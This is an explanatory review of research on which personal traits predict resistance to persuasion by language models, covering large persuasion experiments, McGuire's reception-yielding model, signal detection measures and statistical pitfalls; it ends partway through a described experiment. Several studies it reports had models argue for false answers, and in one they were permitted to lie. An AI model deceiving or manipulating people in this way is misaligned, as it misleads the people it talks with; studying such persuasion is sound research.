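# Which individual traits predict resistance to persuasion by language models

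## Persuasion by language models and the traits thought to resist it

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models that people can converse with in writing. When someone instructs a current model to argue for a position, the people who talk with it usually move toward that position on average, although some move a long way and others hardly at all. Psychologists were studying such differences decades before chatbots existed, often by having people read or listen to a single message. Researchers now want to know whether the traits that seemed to matter in those studies also predict who resists persuasion by a language model.

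Resistance here means that a person's beliefs, attitudes or choices shift little toward what a persuader argues for, whether or not the persuader is right. Someone who ignores good evidence is therefore as resistant as someone who ignores a falsehood. Discernment means being persuaded more by accurate arguments than by misleading ones, and a person can have either trait without the other.

### A typical experiment

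Much of the evidence comes from online experiments that share a basic design. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three large ones, run with UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants first rated their agreement with a statement of political opinion from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a control group or to a text conversation with a model instructed to persuade them of a stance chosen beforehand. These conversations could last from two to ten turns. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards everyone rated the statement again.

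The treatment effect is the average second rating in the persuasion group minus the average second rating in the control group. If the persuasion group ends at 60 and the control group at 51, the effect is nine points. Measuring only how far people moved between their own two ratings would be less reliable, because ratings also drift when people answer carelessly or think again about an issue once someone has raised it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the drift should be about the same in both and the subtraction removes it. In the later experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, which also removes any effect of simply talking to a chatbot.

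### How far people move on average

The 2025 experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Hackenburg and colleagues report 76,977 participants, while Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports more than 42,000 for the same study. Participants could complete more than one conversation, which may explain the difference.

Across the conditions, the average effect was 9.4 points. Among people who initially disagreed with the stance, it was 15.2, no doubt partly because they had more room to move. Simon compares a shift of about ten points to going from mildly opposed to beer to lukewarm about it. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and newer systems have since overtaken all of them. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of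 the conversation's effect remained a month later. The researchers estimated that a model using the most persuasive combination of settings they had tried would move people 15.9 points overall, and 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed.

Much of the models' persuasive effect came from facts, or at least from claims that looked like facts. Models instructed to supply information and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried several ways of giving the model a participant's initial opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, details such as age and party, but this added only 0.43 points on average. That result measures how well a model could tailor its arguments using mostly opinions and demographics, so people may still differ a good deal in how they respond to the same arguments.

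Whether language models persuade better than humans depends on which models and which humans are compared. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference on average (Hedges' g = 0.02, or a fiftieth of a standard deviation). About 76% of the variation in results between studies was more than sampling error would explain. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the twelve estimates came from single written messages, which suit a model less well than conversation does.

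The 2026 experiments used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and much stronger human opponents. Crowd workers moved people by 4.7 points, 8.2 fewer than the models did. The best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament reached 7.2 points, 5.6 behind the models. Elite competitive debaters, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes, reached 8.3 points, 4.6 behind. After two more coaching sessions, they were still 4.1 points behind. The debaters matched the model only when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it to human writing speed and cut its replies from an average of about 300 words to about 50. The meta-analysis is therefore a fair summary for older and static messages, but it understates how persuasive current models are in conversation.

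All of these participants had agreed to take part for a fee. Simon argues that getting people's attention is the harder problem outside the laboratory, and a ten-point effect on people who stay for the whole conversation is little evidence of the effect on those who would have left it.

### The traits

An average shift of nine points could mean that everyone moved nine points, or that a few people moved a lot and the rest didn't move. One experiment gives a rough sense of the spread. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer ten two-choice quiz questions correctly while a partner argued for one of the answers. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for succeeding. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders.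 Claude's rate was 45.7% when it argued for the wrong answer and 88.6% when it argued for the right one, compared with 35.4% and 85.1% for humans.

Individual quiz takers went along with Claude on 10% to 100% of questions. Each person answered only ten questions, so luck could explain much of that range. If everyone had the same 67.5% chance of complying on each question, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, compared with the actual figure of 20. People probably do differ in how readily they comply, but by far less than the extremes suggest. Compliance also includes answers that people would have chosen without any persuasion, which weakens a high rate as evidence that someone is persuadable.

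Researchers have looked at whether trust in AI, knowledge of the subject and general personality may explain why some people resist persuasion by language models more than others, but four other traits come up repeatedly. Prior certainty is how sure a person is of a belief before the conversation. Identity strength is how closely a belief is tied to a group or self-image that the person values, as opposition to a tax might be for a committed party member. Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking. *Individual Differences in Attitude Change*, Briñol and Petty's handbook chapter on the older research, treats it as a stable difference between people. Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and weigh it fairly. A person can have a high need for cognition without this disposition if they enjoy thinking hard but do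 so only to defend what they already believe.

Only some of these are traits in the strict sense. Psychologists understand need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking as traits because they stay roughly the same over long periods and apply across many subjects. Prior certainty is a state of mind about one belief. The same person may be certain that vaccines are safe and have no firm idea whether to build a new railway. Identity strength falls somewhere between, since loyalty to a party or a religion can last a lifetime but affects only the beliefs that the person associates with that group. A researcher who measures a trait once can try to predict how someone will respond on any topic, whereas certainty has to be measured separately for each belief. Even trait measures have limits because, as Briñol and Petty point out, the motives behind traits also vary within one person from one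 situation to the next.

Briñol and Petty also distinguish between a trait's effect on how much someone thinks about a message and its effect on whether they lean toward supporting the message or finding fault with it. People who do a lot of counterarguing, which means producing objections to a message while receiving it, tend to resist persuasion. But more thinking does not guarantee more counterarguing. Someone who thinks hard about a strong argument may well end up more convinced than someone who skimmed it.

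### McGuire's model of reception and yielding

The social psychologist William McGuire gave this problem a simple mathematical form in the 1960s. In McGuire's model a message has to pass two steps before it changes a mind. The person must first take it in, by paying attention and understanding what it says. This is reception. The person must then accept what they have understood, which is yielding. The chance of persuasion is the product of the two:

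P(persuasion) = P(reception) × P(yielding, given reception)

To be persuaded, a reader must understand a message and then accept it. Because the chances of these two steps multiply, a low chance of either makes persuasion unlikely.

A trait can make people more likely to take in an argument but less likely to yield to it, for example by helping them both follow the argument and find its flaws. As an invented illustration, people who score low, middling and high on such a trait might have reception chances of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and yielding chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Multiplying the two chances gives the low group a 0.30 chance of being persuaded, the middle group 0.35 and the high group 0.27. The middle group is the most likely to be persuaded, although it doesn't have the highest chance at either step.

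More of the trait makes a person easier to persuade as long as the proportional gain in reception outweighs the proportional loss in yielding. From the low group to the middle group, reception rises by 40% and yielding falls by about 17%, so their product rises. From the middle group to the high group, reception rises by only 29% while yielding falls by 40%, so the product falls.

McGuire also expected the balance to depend on the situation. The clearest example is the difficulty of the message. In the table below, only reception changes, while the chances of yielding stay the same.

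| Message | Low on the trait | Middle | High on the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately difficult | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| So easy that everyone follows it | 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.60 | 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 |
| Very difficult | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |

The easy message persuades people low on the trait most, while the very difficult one persuades people high on the trait most. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could conclude from sound data that the trait protects people from persuasion or that it makes them more susceptible, depending on the message used.

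In 1992 Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood combined the earlier experiments in a meta-analysis of two such traits, intelligence and self-esteem. *The Intelligent Attitude* (Sternberg, 2022) summarises their findings. Less intelligent people were easier to influence. People with moderate self-esteem were the easiest to influence, as in McGuire's model, while those with high self-esteem tended to resist and those with low self-esteem often failed to understand the message.

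The self-esteem result supports the model better than the intelligence result does, because few other theories predict a hump. The intelligence result also fits if most of the messages were easy enough for nearly everyone to follow, as in the second row of the table. But with the right numbers the model can fit a rising pattern, a falling one or a hump, so it explains little after the fact unless researchers measure reception separately, for example by asking people what the message said.

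Conversation with a language model complicates the first step further. A participant who gets confused can ask for a simpler explanation, which a leaflet cannot provide, and this should most help people who would otherwise have missed the point. But in the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive in the 2025 experiments, the model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6. Those claims have their full effect only if the participant reads them. A person who enjoys effortful thinking is more likely to read them and follow the evidence, which gives the model more chances to persuade, but is also better placed to notice that a statistic is irrelevant or that a conclusion does not follow. The same trait can therefore expose people to persuasion at the first step and protect them at the second, and we cannot tell from the theory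 alone which effect will be larger.

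## Measuring resistance and testing whether a trait predicts it

An experiment can show whether a particular trait, on balance, increases or decreases resistance to a particular kind of message. The researcher has to decide what counts as persuasion, test both correct and incorrect arguments, and compare treatment effects between people who differ on the trait. The last step is to check for several errors that can make a trait look protective when it isn't.

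### Step 1: choose the outcome

The easiest way to measure resistance is to ask people whether a conversation changed their mind, as in Talk2AI (discussed below under need for cognition). But people often use a question about change to report what their attitude is, which Graham and Coppock (2021) call response substitution in *Asking About Attitude Change*. They give the example of a 2017 poll in which some 29% of Alabama voters said that sexual misconduct allegations against Roy Moore, a candidate for the US Senate, made them more likely to support him. Most of them probably meant that they supported him anyway.

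They also compared self-reported change with the effects of the same information in randomised experiments. According to the *Errata* to their article, the self-reports pointed in the opposite direction from the experimental estimate in 12 of 20 comparisons. A format that asks people for their current opinion and then what they would have said without the information pointed the wrong way in only 3 of 20. Response substitution harms research on traits more than random noise would, because committed supporters will tend to report that they have become more supportive. A researcher could then conclude that strong identity makes people easy to persuade, when the supporters have only restated their commitment.

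Asking people how persuasive they found a message has a similar weakness. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of persuasion by language models, cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's conversational style affected trust and empathy but produced no consistent change in charitable donations. Researchers still disagree about how well these ratings work. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites a longitudinal trial in which anti-vaping advertisements that people had rated as more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. This is evidence that ratings can rank messages, but a study of traits has to rank people, and some people may rate every message as persuasive without changing their minds.

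Measuring the change between two ratings of the same statement avoids this problem, and comparing that change with a control group's gives the treatment effect. The measure picks up small shifts, which makes it useful for comparing people. It doesn't show whether anyone will act on the new opinion or still hold it a month later.

A switch from one option before the conversation to another afterwards is easier to interpret. But whether people switch depends partly on how sure they were at the start. Someone who drops from 95% sure to 55% hasn't switched, even though a much smaller drop would be enough to switch someone who started at 51%. Prior certainty will therefore appear to protect against persuasion on this measure even if everyone's confidence falls by the same amount. Studies that record only a final choice need a baseline. In one condition of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated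 Conversations* (2026), the persuasion rate was 28.7% for one model and 50.6% for another, but chance alone would have given 20%.

People often care most about behaviour, which doesn't always follow attitudes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults (*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, 2026). Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model that tried to get them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, while a control group discussed something neutral. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a petition site. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, where support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

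The conditions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Both estimates are imprecise. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results for factual information are better evidence. In the first experiment, instructing the model to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount either way (12 and 13 points). In the second experiment, the same strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures.

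Hackenburg and colleagues' most important result for research on traits is that the effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who had not already supported the petition, while the effects on signing were concentrated among people who had. Prior supporters would therefore seem resistant in a study of attitudes but highly persuadable in a study of behaviour. The researchers checked whether supporters had started too near the top of the seven-point attitude scale to move much higher, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern. The analysis was exploratory, and signing a petition takes little effort, so the split may differ for voting or vaccination. Still, a trait that predicts small changes in opinion may not predict who will refuse to act.

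Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object more broadly to using short-term attitude change as the standard measure. They read transcripts from a 2024 experiment in which the chatbot DebunkBot argued against conspiracy theories that participants had named. Some participants whose beliefs did not change called the chatbot naive or complained that it believed whatever official sources told it. One wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." If that person's belief stays at 80 out of 100, the rating does not distinguish them from someone who weighed the evidence and found it weak. Wardle and colleagues also worry that such conversations could strengthen the belief or put people off chatbots in general. A single rating straight after the conversation is unlikely to reveal either effect.

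They accept that randomised trials are needed to detect persuasion, and want researchers to add transcripts, interviews and later follow-ups. This seems right, although transcripts can't show that a low opinion of the chatbot caused the resistance. People who have already decided to reject an argument may then look for faults in whoever made it. Researchers could test the idea by asking people before the conversation what they think of chatbots, and treating the answer as a possible moderator. The worry about duration is easier to address because researchers can repeat the same question later, as they did a month after the 2025 political experiments. A trait might predict how much of a change lasts without predicting how large it was at first.

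### Step 2: test accurate and misleading persuasion

Suppose three people each have one conversation in which the model argues for something true and another in which it argues for something false. The table shows how many points each person moves toward the model's position.

| Person | Toward the truth | Toward the falsehood | Average movement | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
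| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

C discerns best, although B resists most. A and B are equally bad at discernment, even though A moves six times as far. If an experiment used only misleading arguments, B would look best. If it used only accurate ones, B would look stubborn, and A and C would look the same. So a trait that makes people more like B and less like A will seem to protect them in studies of misinformation and to keep them in error in studies of debunking. Few experiments have had language models argue both sides of the same question. Some on conspiracy theories have, and the discussion of actively open-minded thinking below covers them.

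Signal detection theory describes these differences more exactly. *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, by Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, applies it to judgements of true and false information. Truth sensitivity is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. The acceptance threshold is how convincing a claim must seem before a person accepts it, whether or not it is true. People with a low threshold accept many false claims as well as many true ones.

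Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, give the formulas. H is the proportion of true claims that a person accepts and F is the proportion of false claims that the person accepts:

truth sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

acceptance threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A trusting reader might accept 84% of true headlines and 50% of false ones, while a wary reader might accept 50% of true headlines and 16% of false ones. Both have a truth sensitivity of about 1, but the trusting reader's threshold is about −0.5 and the wary reader's is about 0.5. The wary reader believes fewer false headlines only because they believe fewer headlines overall.

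Altay and Pfänder criticize much research on misinformation because the simple difference, H minus F, mixes up sensitivity with a general tendency to believe. The difference is 34 percentage points for both readers. A third reader who accepts 98% of true headlines and 84% of false ones still has a truth sensitivity of about 1. But the difference drops to 14 points because this reader already accepts almost every true headline.

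The distinction affects how researchers judge attempts to protect people. Some online games are designed to "inoculate" players by teaching them common tricks of manipulation. Gawronski and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which the games made players more sceptical of everything and no better at telling true from false. But Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos made people better at telling true from false, without making them more inclined to reject news in general.

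Gawronski and colleagues add a third factor, myside bias, which is a lower threshold for accepting claims that fit what a person already believes. Measuring all three factors requires both true and false claims, some that fit the participant's views and some that don't. Hubeny and colleagues showed 80 such headlines to 274 American Democrats and Republicans in their first study. Participants were wary on average, accepting 28% of the false headlines and only 46% of the true ones.

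Hubeny and colleagues also measured 15 traits and repeated the study with claims about COVID-19 vaccines. The acceptance threshold strongly predicted who believed falsehoods, but none of the traits had a robust link with the threshold across both topics. A high threshold is the closest thing in this framework to general resistance, so the result is discouraging for the search for a resistant personality. However, judging headlines is only partly comparable to talking with a language model, because people judge a headline in a few seconds and get no reply to their objections.

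A typical persuasion experiment gives each participant only one or a few conversations, far too few to calculate each person's truth sensitivity. Researchers can instead study discernment at the group level. They randomly assign some participants to an accurate persuader and others to a misleading one, with a control group for each, and test whether the trait reduces the effect of misleading arguments more than that of accurate ones.

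### Step 3: test the interaction

Comparing how much high and low scorers on a trait change after talking with the model can give the wrong answer about who resists persuasion, because the two groups may also change by different amounts without the conversation. In an invented example, people with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy hard thinking, move 10 points after the conversation, and people with a low need for cognition move 6. The high scorers seem easier to persuade. But in the control group, high scorers move 5 points in the same direction and low scorers move 1, perhaps because people who enjoy thinking reconsider the issue once a survey has raised it. The treatment effect is therefore 5 points for both groups, and the trait makes no difference to persuasion.

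What matters is whether the treatment effect itself changes with the trait, which statisticians call an interaction. The usual way to estimate it is to fit this equation to the data:

final rating = a + b × treated + c × trait + d × (treated × trait) + error

Here "treated" is 1 for people who talked with the persuasive model and 0 for the control group, and the trait is in standard deviations above or below the average. The coefficient b is the treatment effect for a person with an average score, and c describes how ratings vary with the trait without any persuasion. The coefficient d shows whether the trait predicts resistance, because it is the change in the treatment effect for each standard deviation of the trait. If b is 9 and d is −3, the trait would be strongly protective, since the conversation would move someone one standard deviation above average by 6 points and someone one standard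 deviation below by 12.

Detecting even a trait like that takes a large experiment. In an experiment with 2,000 people, half of them treated, the ratings might have a standard deviation of 25. The slope relating ratings to the trait would then have a standard error of 25/√1,000, or about 0.79 points, in each group. The interaction is the difference between the two slopes, so its standard error would be √(0.79² + 0.79²), or about 1.1 points.

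An experiment has at least an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true value is at least 2.8 standard errors from zero. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) uses this rule in planning a clinical trial. This experiment could therefore reliably detect a slope of about 3.1 points per standard deviation. It would usually miss a slope of 1 or 2, even though 2 points would be useful protection against an average effect of 9.

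Adjusting for people's initial ratings lets a study detect a smaller slope. If the first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, the unexplained standard deviation falls from 25 to 15, and the detectable slope falls to about 1.9 points. Splitting the trait at its median and comparing the "high" and "low" halves reduces precision. For a trait that follows a bell curve, the loss is about the same as from discarding a third of the participants.

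Gelman and colleagues also note that, under some reasonable assumptions, estimating an interaction requires 16 times as many people as estimating an average effect. If a researcher compares the treatment effects in two halves of the sample, the difference between them has twice the standard error of the overall effect. If that difference is also half as large as the overall effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large, and making up for this takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

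Testing whether a trait predicts discernment is even harder. Suppose the same 2,000 people are split evenly between an experiment with accurate arguments and one with misleading arguments. Even after using initial ratings to reduce the standard deviation to 15, researchers could reliably detect a difference between the trait's slopes in the two experiments only if it were about 3.8 points or more. This may be one reason so few studies report on discernment.

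Imprecise trait scales weaken the result further. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than careless answers or a bad choice of questions. On a short scale with a reliability of 0.6, a true slope of 3 points shrinks to 3 × √0.6, or about 2.3. In the experiment with a standard deviation of 25, this lowers the chance of detecting the trait's effect from about 76% to 55%. Most of the trait scales that Hubeny and colleagues used had reliabilities between 0.77 and 0.94, but their measure of truth sensitivity had a reliability of only 0.68, even with 80 headlines per person.

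A non-significant interaction is weak evidence that a trait doesn't matter. If the estimate is −1 with a standard error of 1.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.2 to 1.2, which is consistent with strong protection, no protection or slight harm. Researchers should report the interval and say which slopes it rules out.

In a conversation, unlike in older studies that used fixed messages, a participant's replies influence what the model writes next. Wardle and colleagues point out that one short prompt led DebunkBot to produce about 1.4 million words, and that no two conversations were the same. A person with a high need for cognition, for example, may ask for evidence and get more of it. The interaction between trait and treatment still correctly measures how the effect of having a conversation depends on the trait, but it doesn't show whether people with that trait respond differently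 to the same arguments or elicit different ones. To find out, researchers could show participants fixed transcripts, but the participants would then no longer be conversing with the model.

### Step 4: look for the usual failures

Someone who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can move up by only 5 points. If people with some trait tend to start near the end of the scale that the model is arguing for, they will look resistant because they have little room to move. Yes-or-no outcomes have the same problem, though less obviously. A conversation that raises everyone's inclination to sign a petition by the same underlying amount might raise the chance of signing from 50% to 73% for people who were undecided, but only from 88% to 95% for people who were already keen. Comparing people with similar starting points helps, as does having the model argue in both directions. If a trait reduces movement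 both up and down, a limit at one end of the scale is unlikely to be the reason.

Regression to the mean can change people's ratings even without persuasion. An extreme rating is often partly an accident, such as a slip of the mouse or a passing mood, so the next rating tends to be closer to average. If the average rating is 50 and the correlation between two ratings without persuasion is 0.8, people who first answered 90 will average about 82 the second time, a drop nearly as large as the average effect in the 2025 political experiments. The same change occurs in a control group, so the interaction test removes the problem. In studies that look only at people who had the persuasive conversation, any trait that is correlated with extreme opinions may appear to predict persuasion.

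A person who has just lost an argument to a chatbot may report more trust in AI, or less certainty about everything, than they would have an hour earlier. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that analysing results by something the treatment could have changed distorts the estimated effect. But Matthew Blackwell and colleagues point out that questions asked before the treatment can prime people, for example by making them see it in a more partisan light. The safest approach is to measure traits in a separate survey some days before the treatment.

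Dropping participants after the experiment has begun can cause the same problem. Montgomery and colleagues list this among the common mistakes, and it's easy to make with chatbots. Excluding people who left after one message, on the grounds that they hardly received the treatment, may remove the resistant people the study is trying to identify, because leaving is one of the most effective ways to resist persuasion. Some dropout is unavoidable. In the petition experiments, 4.0% and 2.9% of participants dropped out after assignment, and the researchers found no sign that the rate differed between models or strategies.

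Debunking studies often recruit only people who already hold the false belief. This is reasonable for testing whether believers can be talked out of it, but the results are hard to apply to anyone else. People might believe a conspiracy theory because they rarely examine evidence, or because they examined a lot of it and found something that impressed them. The careful thinkers among these believers would then be mostly people with elaborate reasons, and they might strongly resist debunking. This wouldn't show that careful thinking makes people cling to falsehoods, because the study would have left out everyone whose careful thinking had kept them from believing the theory.

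Running many tests also makes false positives likely. The study by Hubeny and colleagues measured fifteen traits and three outcomes, which make 45 correlations. If none were real and all were independent, about two would be significant at the usual 5% level, and the chance of at least one would be 90%. Hubeny and colleagues corrected for this, and the link between conscientiousness and a higher acceptance threshold disappeared. They also repeated the study on another subject, which is a better check. The danger is greater when a questionnaire has several subscales and the researchers report only the one that gave a significant result. Readers can't correct for tests they don't know about, so researchers should publish their planned tests before collecting the data.

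Machine learning can search thousands of combinations of traits for the people whose views changed least, but the groups it finds will stand out partly by chance. Suppose a researcher divides the 2,000 people in half in 100 unrelated ways, none of which makes any real difference, and compares the treatment effects in the two halves each time. The largest gap would typically be between 5 and 6 points, more than half of a nine-point average effect. To guard against this, researchers can run the search on one part of the data and estimate the treatment effect for the chosen group on another part that the search did not use. A group that still looks resistant in the second part may be worth taking seriously.

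### Similar groups and different individuals

Even a flawless study may find that a trait barely predicts resistance, because different groups of people tend to respond to information in much the same way. Coppock (2022) argues this in *Persuasion in Parallel*, drawing on 23 randomised experiments, most of which used fixed messages such as written arguments or videos. Democrats and Republicans, the young and the old, and the more and less educated start from different opinions, but they usually move in the direction of the information by roughly similar amounts.

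Coppock's 2021 draft of the book separates a strong form of the hypothesis from a weak one. The strong form is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, which Coppock readily admits is false. The weak form is that information doesn't backfire, meaning it doesn't push one group toward the argument and another away from it. None of the experiments in the book found a backfire effect.

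A trait can moderate persuasion even when everyone moves in the same direction. Coppock and two colleagues asked people to read an opinion piece by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Among 860 people from an online labour market, the article moved Republicans by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale and Democrats by 0.54. The gap of 0.59 is more than twice its standard error, so party would count as a moderator in a test of the interaction. Among 518 policy professionals, the effects were 0.52 and 0.29, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Coppock regards such gaps as mild and rarely of political importance. That is fair if the question is whether opponents can be persuaded at all, but a twofold difference matters if the question is who resists most.

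Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. They also found small effects, regardless of who sent or received the message. But an advertisement that barely moves anyone can't show much about who resists. Conversations with language models have larger effects, which leaves more room for traits to make a difference. Most of the groups compared in the study are also demographic or political. Because these groups responded similarly, there is good reason to expect age and party to predict little about resistance. There is weaker reason to expect the same of prior certainty or actively open-minded thinking, which vary widely within every party.

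A more basic objection is that similar averages can hide very different individuals. Gelman and colleagues show this with sets of graphs that all have the same average effect, including one in which some people gain and others lose. Democrats and Republicans could therefore show the same average effect even if, within each party, most of the change came from a few people or some people moved in the opposite direction. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) states the general rule that group averages preserve differences between groups but suppress variation within them.

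An ordinary experiment can't determine how much a conversation's effect varies between individuals, because nobody is in both the treatment and control groups. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) shows that the data can only set bounds, often very wide ones, on the variation that measured traits leave unexplained. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 in the control group and 27 in the treatment group, the standard deviation of individual effects could be as low as 2 points or as high as 52. If we assume that people who would have given high ratings without the conversation also tend to give high ratings after it, the upper limit falls only to about 37.

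The objection is sound, but it doesn't make any particular trait more likely to matter. People may respond very differently for reasons that have little to do with lasting traits, such as what they know about the topic, how tired they are or which argument the model tries first. Researchers could learn more by giving the same people several persuasive conversations and several neutral ones, each on a different topic. If people who resist persuasion on immigration also resist it on energy and taxation, resistance is partly stable within a person and a trait could predict it. If they don't, researchers would do better to measure what people think about each topic, starting with how sure they are of their views.

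## Prior certainty

The surer people are of a belief, the harder it usually is to talk them out of it. Psychologists knew this about human persuasion long before chatbots. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in each of the four experiments with language models in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. The effect was stronger when people's initial answer was right than when it was wrong, so certainty may be linked to discernment as well as resistance.

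### How researchers measure certainty

When a question has a right answer, researchers usually ask people to choose an answer and then rate their confidence in it on a slider. On a two-choice question, 50% often means a pure guess. Jones and colleagues instead used a slider from 0% to 100% on which 0% meant a pure guess, so a participant who was "50% confident" in their experiments was considerably more confident than someone guessing.

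For opinions, researchers more often use an attitude certainty scale, with a few questions such as how certain people are of their view and how convinced they are that it is correct. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (Rucker, Tormala and colleagues, 2014) describes certainty as a judgement people make about their own attitude. It focuses on whether people think their attitude is correct and sets aside whether they are clear about what it is. It also points out that there is no objective measure of certainty. A researcher can check whether the physics answers someone gave with 90% confidence were right 90% of the time, but has no correct answer to check an opinion about a flat tax against.

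Certainty is easy to confuse with extremity, which is how far an opinion lies from neutral. Someone who has read about nuclear power for years may rate it at 50 out of 100 and be certain that the arguments balance, while someone else rates it at 95 on a first impression. Certainty also differs from importance, which is how much a person cares about the subject, because people can be certain of things they don't care about. It differs from knowledge too, because people can be sure of a view while knowing little about it. Researchers can measure knowledge with a quiz or by asking people how much they think they know. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of the field, treats both measures as useful.

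### Why certain people resist

Much of this research goes back to a 1995 book on attitude strength edited by Richard Petty and Jon Krosnick. A strong attitude, in their sense, lasts, resists attack, and affects how people think and act. Krosnick and Petty sorted the features that go with strength into four groups, which Miller and Peterson quote: aspects of the attitude itself, such as extremity; how it is stored in memory, including the knowledge attached to it; the thinking that produced it; and people's beliefs about their own attitude, including how certain they are of it.

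Rucker and colleagues suggest three reasons certainty leads to resistance. People who are sure they are right may demand more evidence before changing their minds, look for faults in opposing arguments, or pay those arguments little attention because they feel they already know enough. In McGuire's terms, the first two reduce yielding and the third reduces reception. None depends on the belief being true, so on this account certainty should protect false beliefs as well as true ones.

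Factors other than good evidence also affect certainty. Rucker and colleagues describe an experiment in which students became more certain of their opinion of a university policy after hearing that most other students shared it. In another, people became more confident as they received more information, even when it did not make them more accurate.

Resisting a message can also raise certainty. In experiments Tormala and Petty published in 2002, participants all argued against the same message, which the researchers described to some as strong and to others as weak. Neither group moved toward the message, but those who thought they had resisted a strong one were more certain of their view afterwards than those who thought they had resisted a weak one. Later work found that people who resisted a message with difficulty became less certain.

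If the same happens with language models, two people whose ratings both stay at 80 may not be equally easy to persuade next time. One may be harder to persuade after resisting a model that seemed persuasive, while the other only just held out. The participants who called DebunkBot naive should have gained little certainty from resisting it. Researchers could test this by repeating the certainty question, along with the opinion question, after the conversation.

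Certainty does not always make people harder to persuade. Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008) argue in *A New Look at the Consequences of Attitude Certainty* that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already has. Greater certainty makes someone who likes everything about a policy more resistant, but it may make someone with mixed feelings easier to persuade, perhaps because they are now sure that the other side has a point. This could help explain why certainty has a mixed record in predicting which opinions stay stable, a record that Luttrell, Petty and Briñol note in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*.

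### Four experiments with right and wrong advisers

Jones and colleagues wrote 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, aiming for ones that people often get wrong. One was whether a bath filled to the brim will overflow when a block of ice floating in it melts (it won't). When they tried the questions out on 90 students, 47% of the answers were right, slightly worse than guessing.

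Each participant in the main experiments answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered again after each conversation. The researchers assigned the adviser one of the two answers, told it to persuade the participant of that answer whether or not it was true, and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

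In the first four conversations, the adviser agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth it always disagreed. The researchers also varied how often the adviser argued for the right answer in the first four. For some participants it did so every time, and for others half the time or never, depending on the experiment. The table shows how the experiments differed.

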